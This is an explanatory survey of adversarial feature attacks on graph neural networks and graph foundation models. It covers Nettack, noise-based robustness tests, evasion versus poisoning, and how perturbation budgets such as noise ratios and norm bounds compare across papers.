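# Adversarial feature perturbation of graph neural networks and pretrained graph models: attack models, robustness metrics and how to compare defences

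## Graph neural networks, pretrained graph models and their node features

Adversarial feature perturbation means deliberately altering the data that describe a graph's nodes to make a machine-learning model predict wrongly. It is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Such attacks predate the current generation of neural networks. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a machine-learning program could learn which words to add to a spam email so that a filter would accept it. Unlike spam filters, graph models combine each node's data with the data of the nodes linked to it, so changing one node's data can alter the prediction for another.

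### Graphs, features and the Cora example

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The adjacency matrix A is N × N, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Row i of the feature matrix X is node i's feature vector, a list of d numbers that describe the node itself. In node classification, every node belongs to one of several classes, some nodes are labelled with their class, and the model has to predict the labels of the others.

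The usual small example is Cora, a network of machine-learning papers. Czech Technical University's *CORA* page lists 2,708 papers, 5,429 citations between them and seven classes, which are research topics such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. Each paper's feature vector has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed dictionary. An entry is 1 if the paper contains that word and 0 otherwise. Télécom Paris counts 49,216 word uses in the whole dataset, or about 18 per paper, so about 1.3% of the entries of X are 1.

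Edge counts for Cora differ between papers for a dull reason. A citation has a direction, but most models ignore it, so each link fills two cells of A, and Xia, Kao and Huang (2024), in *OpenGraph*, accordingly list 10,556 edges. (Half of that is 5,278 rather than 5,429, probably because duplicate and mutual citations merge into one link.)

In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained models on 20 labelled Cora papers per class, 140 in all, and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. An ordinary neural network that used the word vectors without the links reached 55.1%, while their graph convolutional network (GCN), which used both, reached 81.5%. They also rescaled each feature vector before training. The usual method is to divide by the row's sum, which gives a paper with 18 words 18 entries of about 0.056 each. The effect of adding noise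 of a stated size to "Cora features" therefore depends on whether the features have been rescaled.

### One GCN layer by hand

A GCN is a message-passing model. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, adds them to its own with certain weights, and passes the sum through a learned transformation. Kipf and Welling's formula for a layer is

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ )

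Row i of H⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of node i at layer l, and H⁽⁰⁾ is X. The matrix Ã is A with 1s on its diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry d̃ᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one. The two D̃ factors multiply the vector that node j contributes to node i by 1/√(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ). Training sets the weights in W⁽ˡ⁾, and σ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

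Take a node a with two neighbours, b and c, and no other edges. Then d̃ is 3 for a and 2 for each of the others. Node a keeps a third of its own vector and takes 1/√6, about 0.41, of each neighbour's. Suppose there are only two features, with a = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic visible, let W be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let the predicted class be whichever of the two numbers is larger. The first layer gives node a the vector

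0.33 × (1, 0) + 0.41 × (1, 0) + 0.41 × (0, 1) = (0.74, 0.41)

and so the first class. Now an attacker changes b from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and touches nothing else.

| Node | Layers | Before the change to b | After the change to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | (0.74, 0.41) | (0.33, 0.82) |
| c | 1 | (0.41, 0.50) | (0.41, 0.50) |
| a | 2 | (0.78, 0.34) | (0.44, 0.68) |
| c | 2 | (0.51, 0.42) | (0.34, 0.58) |

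Node a switches class after one layer, although its own features are unchanged. Node c has no edge to b, so the change does not reach it in the first layer. In the second layer it receives a's altered vector and switches too. In general, k layers spread a change k steps along the edges. The effect weakens as nodes gain neighbours. If a had 100 neighbours, b's weight in a's sum would fall from 0.41 to about 0.07.

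Other standard graph neural networks (GNNs) differ mainly in how they weight messages. A graph attention network (GAT) computes these weights from the node vectors instead of the neighbour counts, so changing a feature can alter both a message and its weight.

### Kinds of node feature

The simplest node features are 0/1 word vectors, which the citation networks Cora and Citeseer both use. PubMed, another citation network, has 500 TF-IDF values per paper, each of which is high if a word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. Other datasets use dense embeddings, vectors in which nearly every entry is non-zero and no single entry has a plain meaning. In ogbl-collab, a network of coauthors, Xia and colleagues describe each scholar's features as a 128-number average of word embeddings over that person's publications. A language model can also turn a whole text, such as a title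 and abstract, into one vector, and the features then depend on the wording of the text and the choice of language model.

Which changes are realistic depends on the kind of feature. Adding a word to a paper can change a 0 to a 1 in Cora's feature matrix, but Gaussian noise produces entries such as −0.3, which no real paper could have. The same noise on dense embeddings produces vectors with no such visible flaw, although there may be no text that would produce them.

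### Pretraining, prompts and few-shot adaptation

A standard GNN starts from random weights and trains on the graph it will be used on. A pretrained graph model first trains on one or more source graphs and is then applied to a new graph, called the target graph. Researchers call a pretrained graph model a graph foundation model when it is meant to cover many domains and tasks.

*SA²GFM* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pretrains an encoder, the network that turns features and links into an embedding, without class labels. For each node, the method picks a partner from the same part of the graph and trains the encoder to give partners similar embeddings and other nodes dissimilar ones. It then freezes the encoder, so its weights no longer change.

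The method learns much smaller parts on the target graph, including a graph prompt and a routing network. The graph prompt here is a set of learnable multipliers that rescale the node features before they enter the frozen encoder. The routing network sets how much the model relies on the encoder from each source graph. The model averages the embeddings of the labelled examples in each class to get a prototype, then assigns each node to the class with the most similar prototype.

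The labelled examples form the support set. Shi and colleagues use five per class, a five-shot setting, which on Cora would mean 35 labelled papers instead of Kipf and Welling's 140. Accuracy is measured on a separate query set, whose labels the model never receives. With so few labelled examples, accuracy varies widely between runs. The standard deviations Shi and colleagues report over 20 runs often exceed five percentage points, so a small gap between two few-shot models is weak evidence on its own that one is better.

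Some models use no gradient training on the target graph. OpenGraph (Xia et al.) adds one node for each class, links the labelled nodes to their class nodes, and classifies an unlabelled node by predicting which class node it should link to. The literature describes this as zero-shot, although the added edges give the model labels from the target graph.

### How different graphs get into one space

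A GCN's first weight matrix, W⁽⁰⁾, has one row per node feature, so a GCN trained on one graph cannot run on a graph with a different number of features. On Cora the matrix has 1,433 rows, one per dictionary word, and on PubMed it has 500. Padding the vectors to a common length would make the multiplication possible, but column 17 would still stand for one word in Cora and an unrelated one in PubMed. *What Makes Graph Unified?* (2026) defines feature heterogeneity as these differences in both dimension and meaning. A model for many domains therefore needs a component that maps every graph into a common space. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, call this component the alignment layer and treat it as a target in its own right.

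The most common method is truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD factors a matrix into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal of Σ ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Keeping the top d directions gives every node d numbers, whatever the length of its original vector. *Beyond Feature and Structure Alignment* (2026) and Shi and colleagues both prepare features this way. In *AnyGraph*, Xia and Huang (2024) decompose the feature and adjacency matrices separately and add the results, padding with zeros where a graph has fewer than d dimensions. Before adding, they reverse the order of the feature directions so that the strongest ones are not added to the strongest structural ones.

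Truncated SVD gives node features from different graphs the same dimension, but it only partly aligns what the coordinates mean, because the first coordinate is whichever pattern is strongest in each graph. If the pipeline recomputes the decomposition on an attacked matrix, changing enough rows of X also rotates the singular directions, which shifts the coordinates of nodes that were not attacked.

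OpenGraph builds its input from the graph's links. It sums the first few powers of the normalised adjacency matrix, three by default, so that the result also reflects paths of two and three steps. It then uses SVD to compress each node's row into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a spectral token because it derives from the matrix's singular values. Node features affect this input only through extra edges, which the model adds between the pairs of nodes whose feature vectors have the largest inner products. A feature attack on OpenGraph can therefore work only by changing which pairs those are.

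A third approach represents nodes and edges as text. *One for All* (OFA, 2023) describes them in ordinary sentences and encodes the sentences with a language model, so that citation networks, molecules and knowledge graphs share one embedding space. ZeroG, a later model, also works in a text space. Kumar and Mishra describe both models as making predictions from the similarity between a node's embedding and a class's embedding. Using text gives features from different graphs the same dimension and comparable meanings, but only if the nodes can be described in words.

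GFT, another model Kumar and Mishra examine, uses a discrete codebook, a fixed list of vectors called tokens. It computes an embedding z of the tree of neighbours around a node and replaces z with the nearest token. Small changes to z have no effect on the output unless z crosses the boundary between two tokens, in which case the output changes abruptly.

GraphAny avoids a common feature space and solves for new weights on every graph. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, start from a linear model with processed features F, for instance F = ĀX, where Ā averages over neighbours. The weights that best fit the known labels in the least-squares sense have a closed form, so the prediction for all nodes is

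Ŷ = F F_L⁺ Y_L

where F_L holds the rows of F for the labelled nodes, F_L⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix) and Y_L holds the labels. The answer has the right shape for any number of features or classes. GraphAny does this in five channels: one with the raw features, two that average over neighbours once or twice, and two that take the difference from the neighbours once or twice. A small attention module then weights the five predictions for each node. Its only inputs are normalised distances between those predictions, and so it transfers. After training on one graph with 120 labelled nodes, GraphAny averaged 67.26% accuracy on 30 others.

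*Bridging Input Feature Spaces Towards Graph Foundation Models* (2026) proposes ALL-IN, a method that replaces feature vectors with a matrix of covariances between nodes. The size of this matrix depends on the number of nodes, not the number of features.

### Evasion, poisoning and control over one's own features

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data after training, leaving the weights fixed and looking for inputs for which the model's output is wrong. Poisoning changes the training data and therefore the learned weights, which can cause errors even on inputs that nobody altered.

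For few-shot models, Shi and colleagues define evasion as an attack on the query set when the model has adapted on a clean support set, and poisoning as an attack that alters the whole support set before the model adapts. With five examples per class, each example is a fifth of the labelled data for that class. GraphAny does not fit neatly into either category. It solves for new weights from the labelled nodes of each new graph, so an attacker who alters those nodes long after pretraining still changes the weights.

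Fraud detection is one of the twelve application domains surveyed in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026). A payment service might represent accounts as nodes and transfers as edges, and classify each account as honest or fraudulent. The node features come from account profiles and include the stated occupation, a description of the business, the age of the account and the usual size of a payment. Account holders write some of these themselves and can influence others. A fraud ring that runs many accounts can easily rewrite its descriptions, but it can link to an honest customer only if that customer sends or accepts money. Message passing adds the ring's features to the representations of customers who have traded with it, so the rewritten profiles can push honest accounts towards "fraudulent" as well as the ring's own towards "honest". With enough errors of both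 kinds, the scores are of little use to investigators.

The ring controls only its own rows of X, though, and it cannot make an account older than it is. Kumar and Mishra regard text edits as realistic where the attacker supplies the content, and note that edits to numerical features require the attacker to control those attributes. An experiment that alters every row of X at once models a different situation, perhaps a breach of the database or a fault in the software that computes the features.

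## What counts as a non-targeted feature attack

A non-targeted feature attack changes the node features of a graph, leaves the edges alone, and aims to make a model wrong about as many nodes as possible. For a trained model f with fixed weights θ, the attacker looks for the altered feature matrix X′ that attains

max over X′ ∈ B(X) of (1/|T|) Σ_{v∈T} 1[ f_θ(A, X′)_v ≠ y_v ], with T = V_test

Here f_θ(A, X′)_v is the class the model predicts for node v, and y_v is the true class. The bracket is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. T is the set of nodes whose errors count, in this case the whole test set. B(X) is the set of feature matrices the attacker's budget allows, such as all those that differ from X in at most 100 entries. Because the error count is discrete, attackers usually maximise a smooth loss instead.

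That is the evasion version. In a poisoning attack the weights also depend on X′, so the attacker must anticipate the result of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, write this as max_δ min_θ L(f_θ(G + δ), y_T), where δ is any permitted change to the graph G and L is the training loss. The inner minimum is best read as training the model on its own labelled nodes, with T used only to score the attack, although taken literally it fits the model to the labels of T. T is a single node in a targeted attack and the test set in a non-targeted one, so the formula covers both.

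When T = V_test, the attacker must use the same X′ for every test node. An edit that makes the model misclassify one node may also correct its prediction for a neighbour, so the attacker may have to give up some misclassifications to gain others.

### Nettack, an attack on one node at a time

Feature attacks on graph neural networks go back to Nettack, the method that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced. (They cite a precedent from 2013, which considered adversarial feature noise for an older family of graph classifiers.) Nettack edits both edges and 0/1 features, and it maximises

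max_{c ≠ c_old} ln Z_{v₀,c} − ln Z_{v₀,c_old}

where v₀ is the target node, Z_{v₀,c} is the probability the model gives to class c for that node, and c_old is its original class. A positive value means that the model now misclassifies v₀. To make the search fast, Nettack works on a simplified GCN without the nonlinear function, which makes the class scores linear in X. The effect of flipping any one feature is then easy to compute. Nettack makes the most damaging single flip, of an edge or a feature, and repeats until the budget runs out.

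Nettack is a targeted attack because its objective includes only the prediction for v₀. Effects on other nodes' predictions do not change the score. Running it on many nodes does not make it non-targeted, because each target gets its own altered graph. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 targets per data split and allowed d + 2 changes for each, where d is the target's number of neighbours. On their version of Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after it, but the 1% combines results from separately altered graphs and is not the model's accuracy on any one of them. Nodes in the original graph have 5.7 neighbours on average, so separate attacks on all 2,248 unlabelled nodes would take about 17,000 changes if no two attacks shared a change. The graph has 7,981 edges.

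A limit on the number of changes did not seem enough to Zügner and colleagues, who also wanted the altered graph to look normal. For features, they restrict which words may appear together. Two words count as linked if they occur together in some paper of the original graph. To decide whether word i may be added to paper u, imagine picking one of the paper's words at random and stepping from it to a random linked word. The chance of landing on i is

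p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) Σ_{j∈S_u} E_ij / d_j

where S_u is the set of words in the paper, E_ij is 1 if i and j are linked, and d_j is the number of words linked to j. Nettack may add the word if this chance exceeds half of the highest value possible, which is the value for a word linked to everything in the paper.

Suppose a paper contains only "kernel", linked to 10 words, and "show", linked to 1,000. The highest value is ½ × (1/10 + 1/1,000), or about 0.05, so the threshold is about 0.025. A word linked only to "kernel" scores 0.05 and passes, while one linked only to "show" scores 0.0005 and fails, because nearly every word appears beside "show". Without the rule, Nettack's most frequent edits included "david" in papers on neural networks and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, though neither word occurred in papers of that class. With the rule, its edits used words like "bayesian"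 and "inference" for the neural network papers.

Deleting a word is always allowed because it creates no new pair of words. Later attacks often have no such rule. Kumar and Mishra put no limit on feature edits beyond the budget, so they treat their results as an upper bound on an attacker's power.

### Goal, capability, knowledge and timing

"Targeted" is ambiguous because it can refer to the nodes an attacker wants to affect or to the wrong class the attacker wants the model to output. Nettack is targeted only in the first sense, because any wrong class counts as a success. Kumar and Mishra call one variant of their attack on GFT's codebook targeted because it steers an embedding towards a chosen token.

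The number of nodes an attacker alters is also separate from the number they want misclassified. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a feature-only attack that alters selected "influencer" nodes to cause an error at one target sensor. In one experiment every node except the target is an influencer, so nearly every row of X may change, but the attack is still targeted. An attacker who controls ten accounts can mount a non-targeted attack by choosing those accounts' features to maximise errors over the whole graph.

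A structure attack adds or removes edges, so it changes A. Node injection adds new nodes with their own features and edges, which enlarges both matrices but leaves the existing feature rows unchanged. Attacks are classified by what the attacker edits. For example, the defence GCNJaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and a feature edit that changes which edges it deletes is still a feature attack. Which kind of attack is more realistic depends on the application. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on attacks that distort a model's confidence, studies changes to edges on the grounds that a bank fraudster can fake transactions more easily than change a feature such as a user's age, though this reasoning does not apply to profile text.

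In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden response to a trigger and activates it later. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls pretraining and releases the model to the public. Attaching a trigger of three interconnected nodes to a target should then make the model predict a class the attacker chose. The attacker also wants the model to behave as before on clean inputs, so that clean accuracy does not change. However, the method leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only a trigger generator, which makes it close to targeted node injection.

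Kumar and Mishra distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the model. A grey-box attacker has no gradients from the victim model and works on a substitute, called a surrogate. A black-box attacker sees only output scores, or transfers an attack made elsewhere. Nettack is grey-box by this definition, since it attacks a simplified GCN and then applies the altered graph to other models.

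Attacks also differ in how much of the data the attacker knows. By default Nettack uses the whole graph, but Zügner and colleagues also tried it with only the part nearest the target. Direct edits to the target still did serious damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, while attacks through other nodes needed about 75%. The formal definition also uses the test labels, which a real attacker would rarely have, but the model's predictions on the clean graph can be used instead.

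The distinction between attacking before and after training is less clear on graphs than elsewhere. Node classification is usually transductive, which means the test nodes and their features are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. Someone who alters a test node before training therefore also alters the training data, so Zügner and colleagues regard retraining after the attack as the realistic case and report most of their results that way.

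### Random noise under the name of attack

The definition requires a maximum, which implies a search, but many papers use the word "attack" where there is no search. In *Graph Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed training GNNs to keep only the information that helps predict the labels. They tested this method with Nettack. Because Nettack does most of its damage through edges, they added an experiment on features alone under the heading "Only Feature Attacks". After training, they added independent Gaussian noise, which they call a random perturbation, to every feature of every node, in proportion to a noise ratio λ.

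Shi and colleagues use the same noise formula and label it "Non-targeted Attack (Noise)", with Nettack as the targeted attack. The thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) lists both Gaussian noise and a white-box gradient-based method as "node features attacks". Elsewhere, "attack" implies optimisation. Zhang and colleagues define robustness by the worst permitted perturbation, though they test only changes to edges. Kumar and Mishra use random perturbations of equal budget only as a control.

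Testing with noise is reasonable. Features can contain accidental errors, such as when a sensor drifts or text recognition garbles a page, and a model that fails under such errors is a bad model even if nobody attacks it. The test takes little compute and needs no gradients. Every model can also receive the same noisy data, so the comparison does not depend on how well someone tuned an attack against each one. Noise is arguably what an attacker with no knowledge would try, although such an attacker could also swap feature vectors between nodes.

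One argument for reserving "attack" for optimised perturbations is that an attacker who can choose a perturbation has no reason to pick one at random. Zügner and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which someone creates deliberately to mislead a model, from outliers that occur naturally in data.

The two tests also estimate different quantities. Noise gives the average error over random perturbations, while an optimised attack approximates the largest error within the budget. An average cannot exceed the maximum over the same set, so noise gives only a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause. (Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so for a strict comparison the draws must be cut or rescaled to fit the budget.) A model that fails under noise would therefore also fail under a competent attack of that size, but a paper cannot conclude from stability under Gaussian noise that a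 model resists non-targeted attacks.

"Random feature noise" is the better name for what Wu and Shi and their colleagues did. The table compares their tests with the others.

| Test | What changes | Errors that count | Choice of change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, Wu and colleagues | Features of all nodes | All test nodes | Random | After training |
| Noise, Shi and colleagues | Features of the support set | The query set | Random | Before adaptation |
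| Nettack, Zügner and colleagues | Edges and 0/1 features | One node | Optimised on a surrogate | Before or after training |
| Feature attack, Kumar and Mishra | Node features | All test nodes | Optimised | After training |
| Backdoor, Luo and colleagues | Three added trigger nodes | One node, towards a chosen class | Optimised | Prepared in pretraining, used later |

### Borderline cases

SA²GFM's tests add noise only to the support set, the five labelled examples per class. On Wiki-CS, a network of 11,701 Wikipedia articles in ten classes, that is 50 nodes, or 0.4% of the rows of X. Wu and colleagues alter every row after training, so the same λ describes different experiments in the two papers. SA²GFM's version counts as poisoning because of its timing, and it can harm the whole query set because the model compares every query node with averages of the labelled examples. But the noise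 is not chosen to do harm. Averaging five independent errors also shrinks them, to about 45% of their original size if the encoder were linear. An attacker would shift all five examples in the same direction, and averaging would then give no protection.

Setting all the features of half the nodes to 0 produces missing data if the nodes are selected at random or by a disk failure, but it is an optimised attack, with a budget measured as a share of nodes, if someone selects them to maximise the model's errors. On Cora, blanking half the papers would delete roughly 24,600 words. Nettack's co-occurrence rule would allow every deletion, even though a paper with no words is conspicuous, so only the limit on the number of changes would prevent the attack.

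OFA and ZeroG compare each node with a text description of each class, and Kumar and Mishra attack these descriptions. Editing one description shifts every node's score for that class. The attack is non-targeted and optimised, but it leaves X unchanged, so it is not a feature attack under the formal definition. If a model represented each class as an extra node whose features came from the description, the same edit would change one row of X and would qualify. Counting altered nodes is not a sensible way to compare such an edit with changes to ordinary nodes, and Kumar and Mishra report results for each kind of edit separately.

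The hardest case is a change so large that it arguably changes the node's true label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by adding a reference classifier g that stands in for the truth. An altered graph is adversarial for a model f at node v only if f and g agree on the clean graph and the alteration changes f's prediction but not g's. If g's prediction changes and f's does not, the paper calls f over-robust, because it keeps a label that no longer holds. A model that puts every node in one class shows why both notions are needed. It is useless, but it has no adversarial examples because no attack can change its output.

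Gosch and colleagues obtained a trustworthy g by generating artificial graphs from known probabilities, which let them calculate the best possible classifier. For most nodes, the usual limits on edge changes allowed many graphs in which the node's most likely class had changed. Every GNN they examined was over-robust to some of these changes. Their definitions also cover features, but their experiments change only edges, so they don't show how often the usual feature budgets have the same problem.

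For example, suppose nodes have one feature and no edges, and belong to two classes with equal spread, centred on −1 and +1. A node at 0.8 most likely belongs to the +1 class. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move it no lower than 0.3, so a changed prediction is a model error. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker can move it to −0.7, where the best possible classifier would also change its prediction, but ordinary accuracy counts the change as an error in both cases.

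Heavy Gaussian noise tends to obscure a node's features rather than move the node into another class. Even the best classifier would then have to rely on the edges, so some of the accuracy lost at high λ is unavoidable.

Whether a feature edit changes a node's true label depends on what the label describes. A Cora label describes a paper's topic, so if an attacker replaces all 18 of a paper's words with those of a paper on genetic algorithms, the old label is hard to defend, even if its citations still fit that label. In fraud detection, a fraudulent account stays fraudulent however its owner rewrites the profile. Misclassifying it is therefore a real error even after a very large edit, though the remaining information may be too little for any model to classify it correctly.

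## How the strength of a feature attack is set

In the one-feature example, a budget of 0.5 or 1.5 is a distance along a line, with only one way to measure it. Each paper in the Cora dataset has 1,433 features. An attacker can change all of them slightly or a few completely, and which change counts as larger depends on the measure. Studies of feature attacks use at least seven measures, and preprocessing changes what most of them mean.

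### The noise ratio λ

The noise test of Wu and colleagues replaces feature j of node v with

x′_vj = x_vj + λ · r · ε_vj, where r = (1/N) Σ_v max_j x_vj

Each ε_vj is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The reference amplitude r is the mean, over all nodes, of each node's largest feature value. Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies r by ten, so the same λ gives the same noise relative to the features. Since r is one number for the whole graph, the noise has the same standard deviation, λr, for every feature of every node. On Cora's 0/1 features, r is 1 because the largest value in any paper with at least one word is 1.

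Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They trained each model from five random seeds and drew the noise five times per seed, so each result they report is an average over 25 runs.

Shi and colleagues use the same formula with λ at 0.4 and 0.8, but apply it only to the support set, which on Cora is 35 of the 2,708 rows of X. In their structure test, λ is the share of edges removed, so λ = 0.4 means deleting 40% of the edges.

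Shi and colleagues call r the "reference amplitude" of the original features without defining it. They may have meant the 2020 definition, but r could also be, for example, the standard deviation of all the entries in X. On Cora's 0/1 features that standard deviation is about 0.11, which would make the noise nine times weaker than under the 2020 definition at the same λ.

### How long the noise is compared with the features

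A more comparable number is the noise-to-signal ratio, the length of the noise vector divided by the length of the feature vector. Length here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. With d entries of standard deviation λr, the noise has a length of about λr√d, so

noise-to-signal ratio ≈ λ · r · √d / ‖x_v‖₂

A Cora paper with 18 words has a feature vector of length √18, or about 4.2. At λ = 0.4 the noise has length 0.4 × √1,433, or about 15.1, which is 3.6 times as long. For any 0/1 vector with k ones among d features and r = 1, this ratio is λ√(d/k), so the same λ is a stronger attack when the dictionary is longer. Citeseer has 3,703 features, and an 18-word paper there would have a ratio of 5.7 at λ = 0.4.

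A dense vector of 128 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a length of about s√128, and its largest entry is about 2.6s on average. The √128 cancels, so the ratio of the noise's length to the vector's length is about 2.6λ, or about 1 at λ = 0.4.

| λ | Used by | Ratio, Cora paper with 18 words | Ratio, dense vector of 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Shi and colleagues | 3.6 | 1.0 |
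| 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | Shi and colleagues | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | Wu and colleagues | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | Wu and colleagues | 13.4 | 3.9 |

Real embeddings are less uniform than this. If one coordinate were ten times its usual size at every node, r would rise to 10s but the length of the vector would rise by only about a third, and the ratio at λ = 0.4 would be 3.0 instead of 1.0. The strength of an attack with λ = 0.4 can therefore vary even among dense datasets of the same dimension.

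None of these perturbations is small. λ would have to be about 0.01 on Cora and 0.04 on the dense vector for the noise to be a tenth as long as the features. Two 18-word papers with no words in common differ in 36 entries, so they are √36 = 6 apart. Noise at λ = 0.4 moves a paper two and a half times as far as replacing all its words would.

The length of a perturbation is a poor guide to the damage it does, because random noise has no preferred direction. Wu and colleagues' GCN still classified 64% of Cora's test papers correctly with noise at λ = 0.5, but an attacker who could choose any change of the same length could do much more damage. From about λ = 0.16 upwards, the noise has a length of at least 6. A chosen change that long could turn a typical paper's feature vector into that of a paper on another topic, so the original label might no longer be correct. The λ values in the noise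 literature are therefore much too large to reuse as budgets for optimised attacks on Cora.

### Norm bounds and counts

Optimised attacks usually come with a hard limit b on the change δ_v = x′_v − x_v to a node's features. The three common limits are

‖δ_v‖₂ ≤ b, ‖δ_v‖_∞ = max_j |δ_vj| ≤ b, ‖δ_v‖₀ = number of entries with δ_vj ≠ 0 ≤ b

The ℓ2 bound limits the total length of the change, the ℓ∞ bound limits the change to any single entry, and the ℓ0 bound limits how many entries change. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) recommend such norms for continuous features and more complicated limits where the data require them. In their experiments, they change only edges, with an ℓ0 budget.

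An ℓ∞ bound suits dense features better than sparse ones. With b = 0.1 on Cora, an attacker cannot add or delete a single word but can shift all 1,433 entries by 0.1, a combined change with ℓ2 length 3.8, nearly that of the paper's own feature vector. An ℓ0 bound limits how many entries change but not how far each one moves, which leaves the size of the attack unbounded on continuous data. On 0/1 data every change has size 1, so k flips always have ℓ2 length √k, and the ℓ0 bound limits length too.

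ℓ2 and ℓ0 limits can apply to each node or to the whole matrix, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose the attacker may flip one entry in each of Cora's 2,708 papers. As a total, the same 2,708 flips are enough to replace all 18 words in 75 papers and leave the rest alone. An ℓ∞ bound avoids this ambiguity, because a limit on each entry is the same limit whether one looks at a row or at all of X.

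A feature budget given as a percentage must specify what it is a percentage of. Mujkanovic and colleagues set their edge budgets as a percentage of the existing edges, using 5% for attacks on the whole test set after training and 2.5% for attacks before training. The equivalent for Cora's features is a percentage of the 49,216 ones in X, so a 1% budget allows 492 flips. If the 1% is taken from all the entries in X instead, it allows about 38,800 flips, enough to set 79% of the ones to zero.

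Some budgets count edge and feature changes together. Wu and colleagues allowed Nettack between one and four changes per target, each to an edge or a feature. On each dataset, at least 99.1% of Nettack's changes were to edges, so the results give almost no evidence about a budget of four feature flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues list how to balance the two kinds of change within one budget as an open challenge, and leave joint attacks to future work.

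They also suggest how to choose the largest budget worth testing. For edge attacks, they stop increasing the budget once a model that ignores the edges would do better. For feature attacks, they propose label propagation as the baseline, which spreads the known labels along the edges and never uses the features. Once an attacked GNN does worse than label propagation, its users would be better off discarding the features.

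### Budgets stated as shares

A budget can also limit the number of nodes an attacker alters, |S| ≤ ρN, where S is the set of altered nodes, ρ the permitted share and N the number of nodes in the graph. This fits an attacker who controls only some accounts. It also requires a separate limit on the change to each node and a rule for choosing S. The rule matters because a node with 100 neighbours sends its features to all of them in a GCN's first layer, so an attacker who can pick well-connected nodes can do more with 1% of the nodes than one who is given a random 1%.

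A masking ratio is the share of the features that a test deletes. In *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs*, Liu, Ding and Xie (2026) set the whole feature vectors of randomly chosen nodes to zero, at ratios from 0 to 0.5 and only at evaluation. On Cora, masking half the nodes this way leaves some papers intact and others with no words. Masking half of the individual entries would delete about as many words but leave every paper with about nine. The meaning of a zero vector also depends on how the features are encoded. With 0/1 word features it represents a paper with no words, but with features centred by subtracting their means it represents the average node.

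*GFMate* (Jiang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) uses "feature noise" in another sense, to mean shuffling the features of test nodes, at ratios of up to 50%. If shuffling means that nodes exchange whole vectors, every vector still comes from a real node, and with seven classes of equal size about one shuffled node in seven would receive a vector from its own class. If it means permuting the entries within each vector, a Cora paper keeps the same number of words, but the words become arbitrary.

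The table puts several kinds of change to one 18-word Cora paper on the same scale.

| Change | Entries changed | Largest single change | Length | Length relative to the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Shift every entry by 0.1 | 1,433 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| Delete all words | 18 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Replace all words with 18 others | 36 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian noise, λ = 0.4 | 1,433 | about 1.4 | 15.1 | 3.6 |

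When the features come from text, the budget is often the share of words edited, so 10% of a 150-word abstract is 15 edits. If the features are a Cora-style word list, edits to words outside the dictionary do nothing, while 15 well-chosen substitutions could replace most of the abstract's 18 dictionary words. A repeated word takes more edits to remove, because its entry stays at 1 until the attacker has removed every occurrence. With a language-model embedding, the number of edits does not determine how far the vector moves, and inserting a single "not" might matter more than substituting ten synonyms.

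The last kind of budget limits changes to representations inside the model. If z is a node's representation after the alignment layer, the attacker may change it to any z′ with ‖z′ − z‖₂ ≤ ρ‖z‖₂. This gives models with different inputs a common scale, but there may be no text or feature vector that produces z′. A small ρ can also allow a change that is large compared with the distance between classes. If all the representations share a component of length 10 and the classes differ by a distance of 1, ρ = 0.1 is enough to move a node from one class to another.

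### Before or after preprocessing

Most pipelines transform the features before the model uses them, and an attack can perturb them at any stage. Row normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its sum, shrinks an 18-word Cora vector from length 4.2 to 0.24. An ℓ2 bound of 1 is therefore about a quarter of the vector's length before this step and more than four times its length after it. Adding a nineteenth word gives an ℓ0 count of 1 before normalisation but 19 after it, because the other 18 entries also fall from 1/18 to 1/19.

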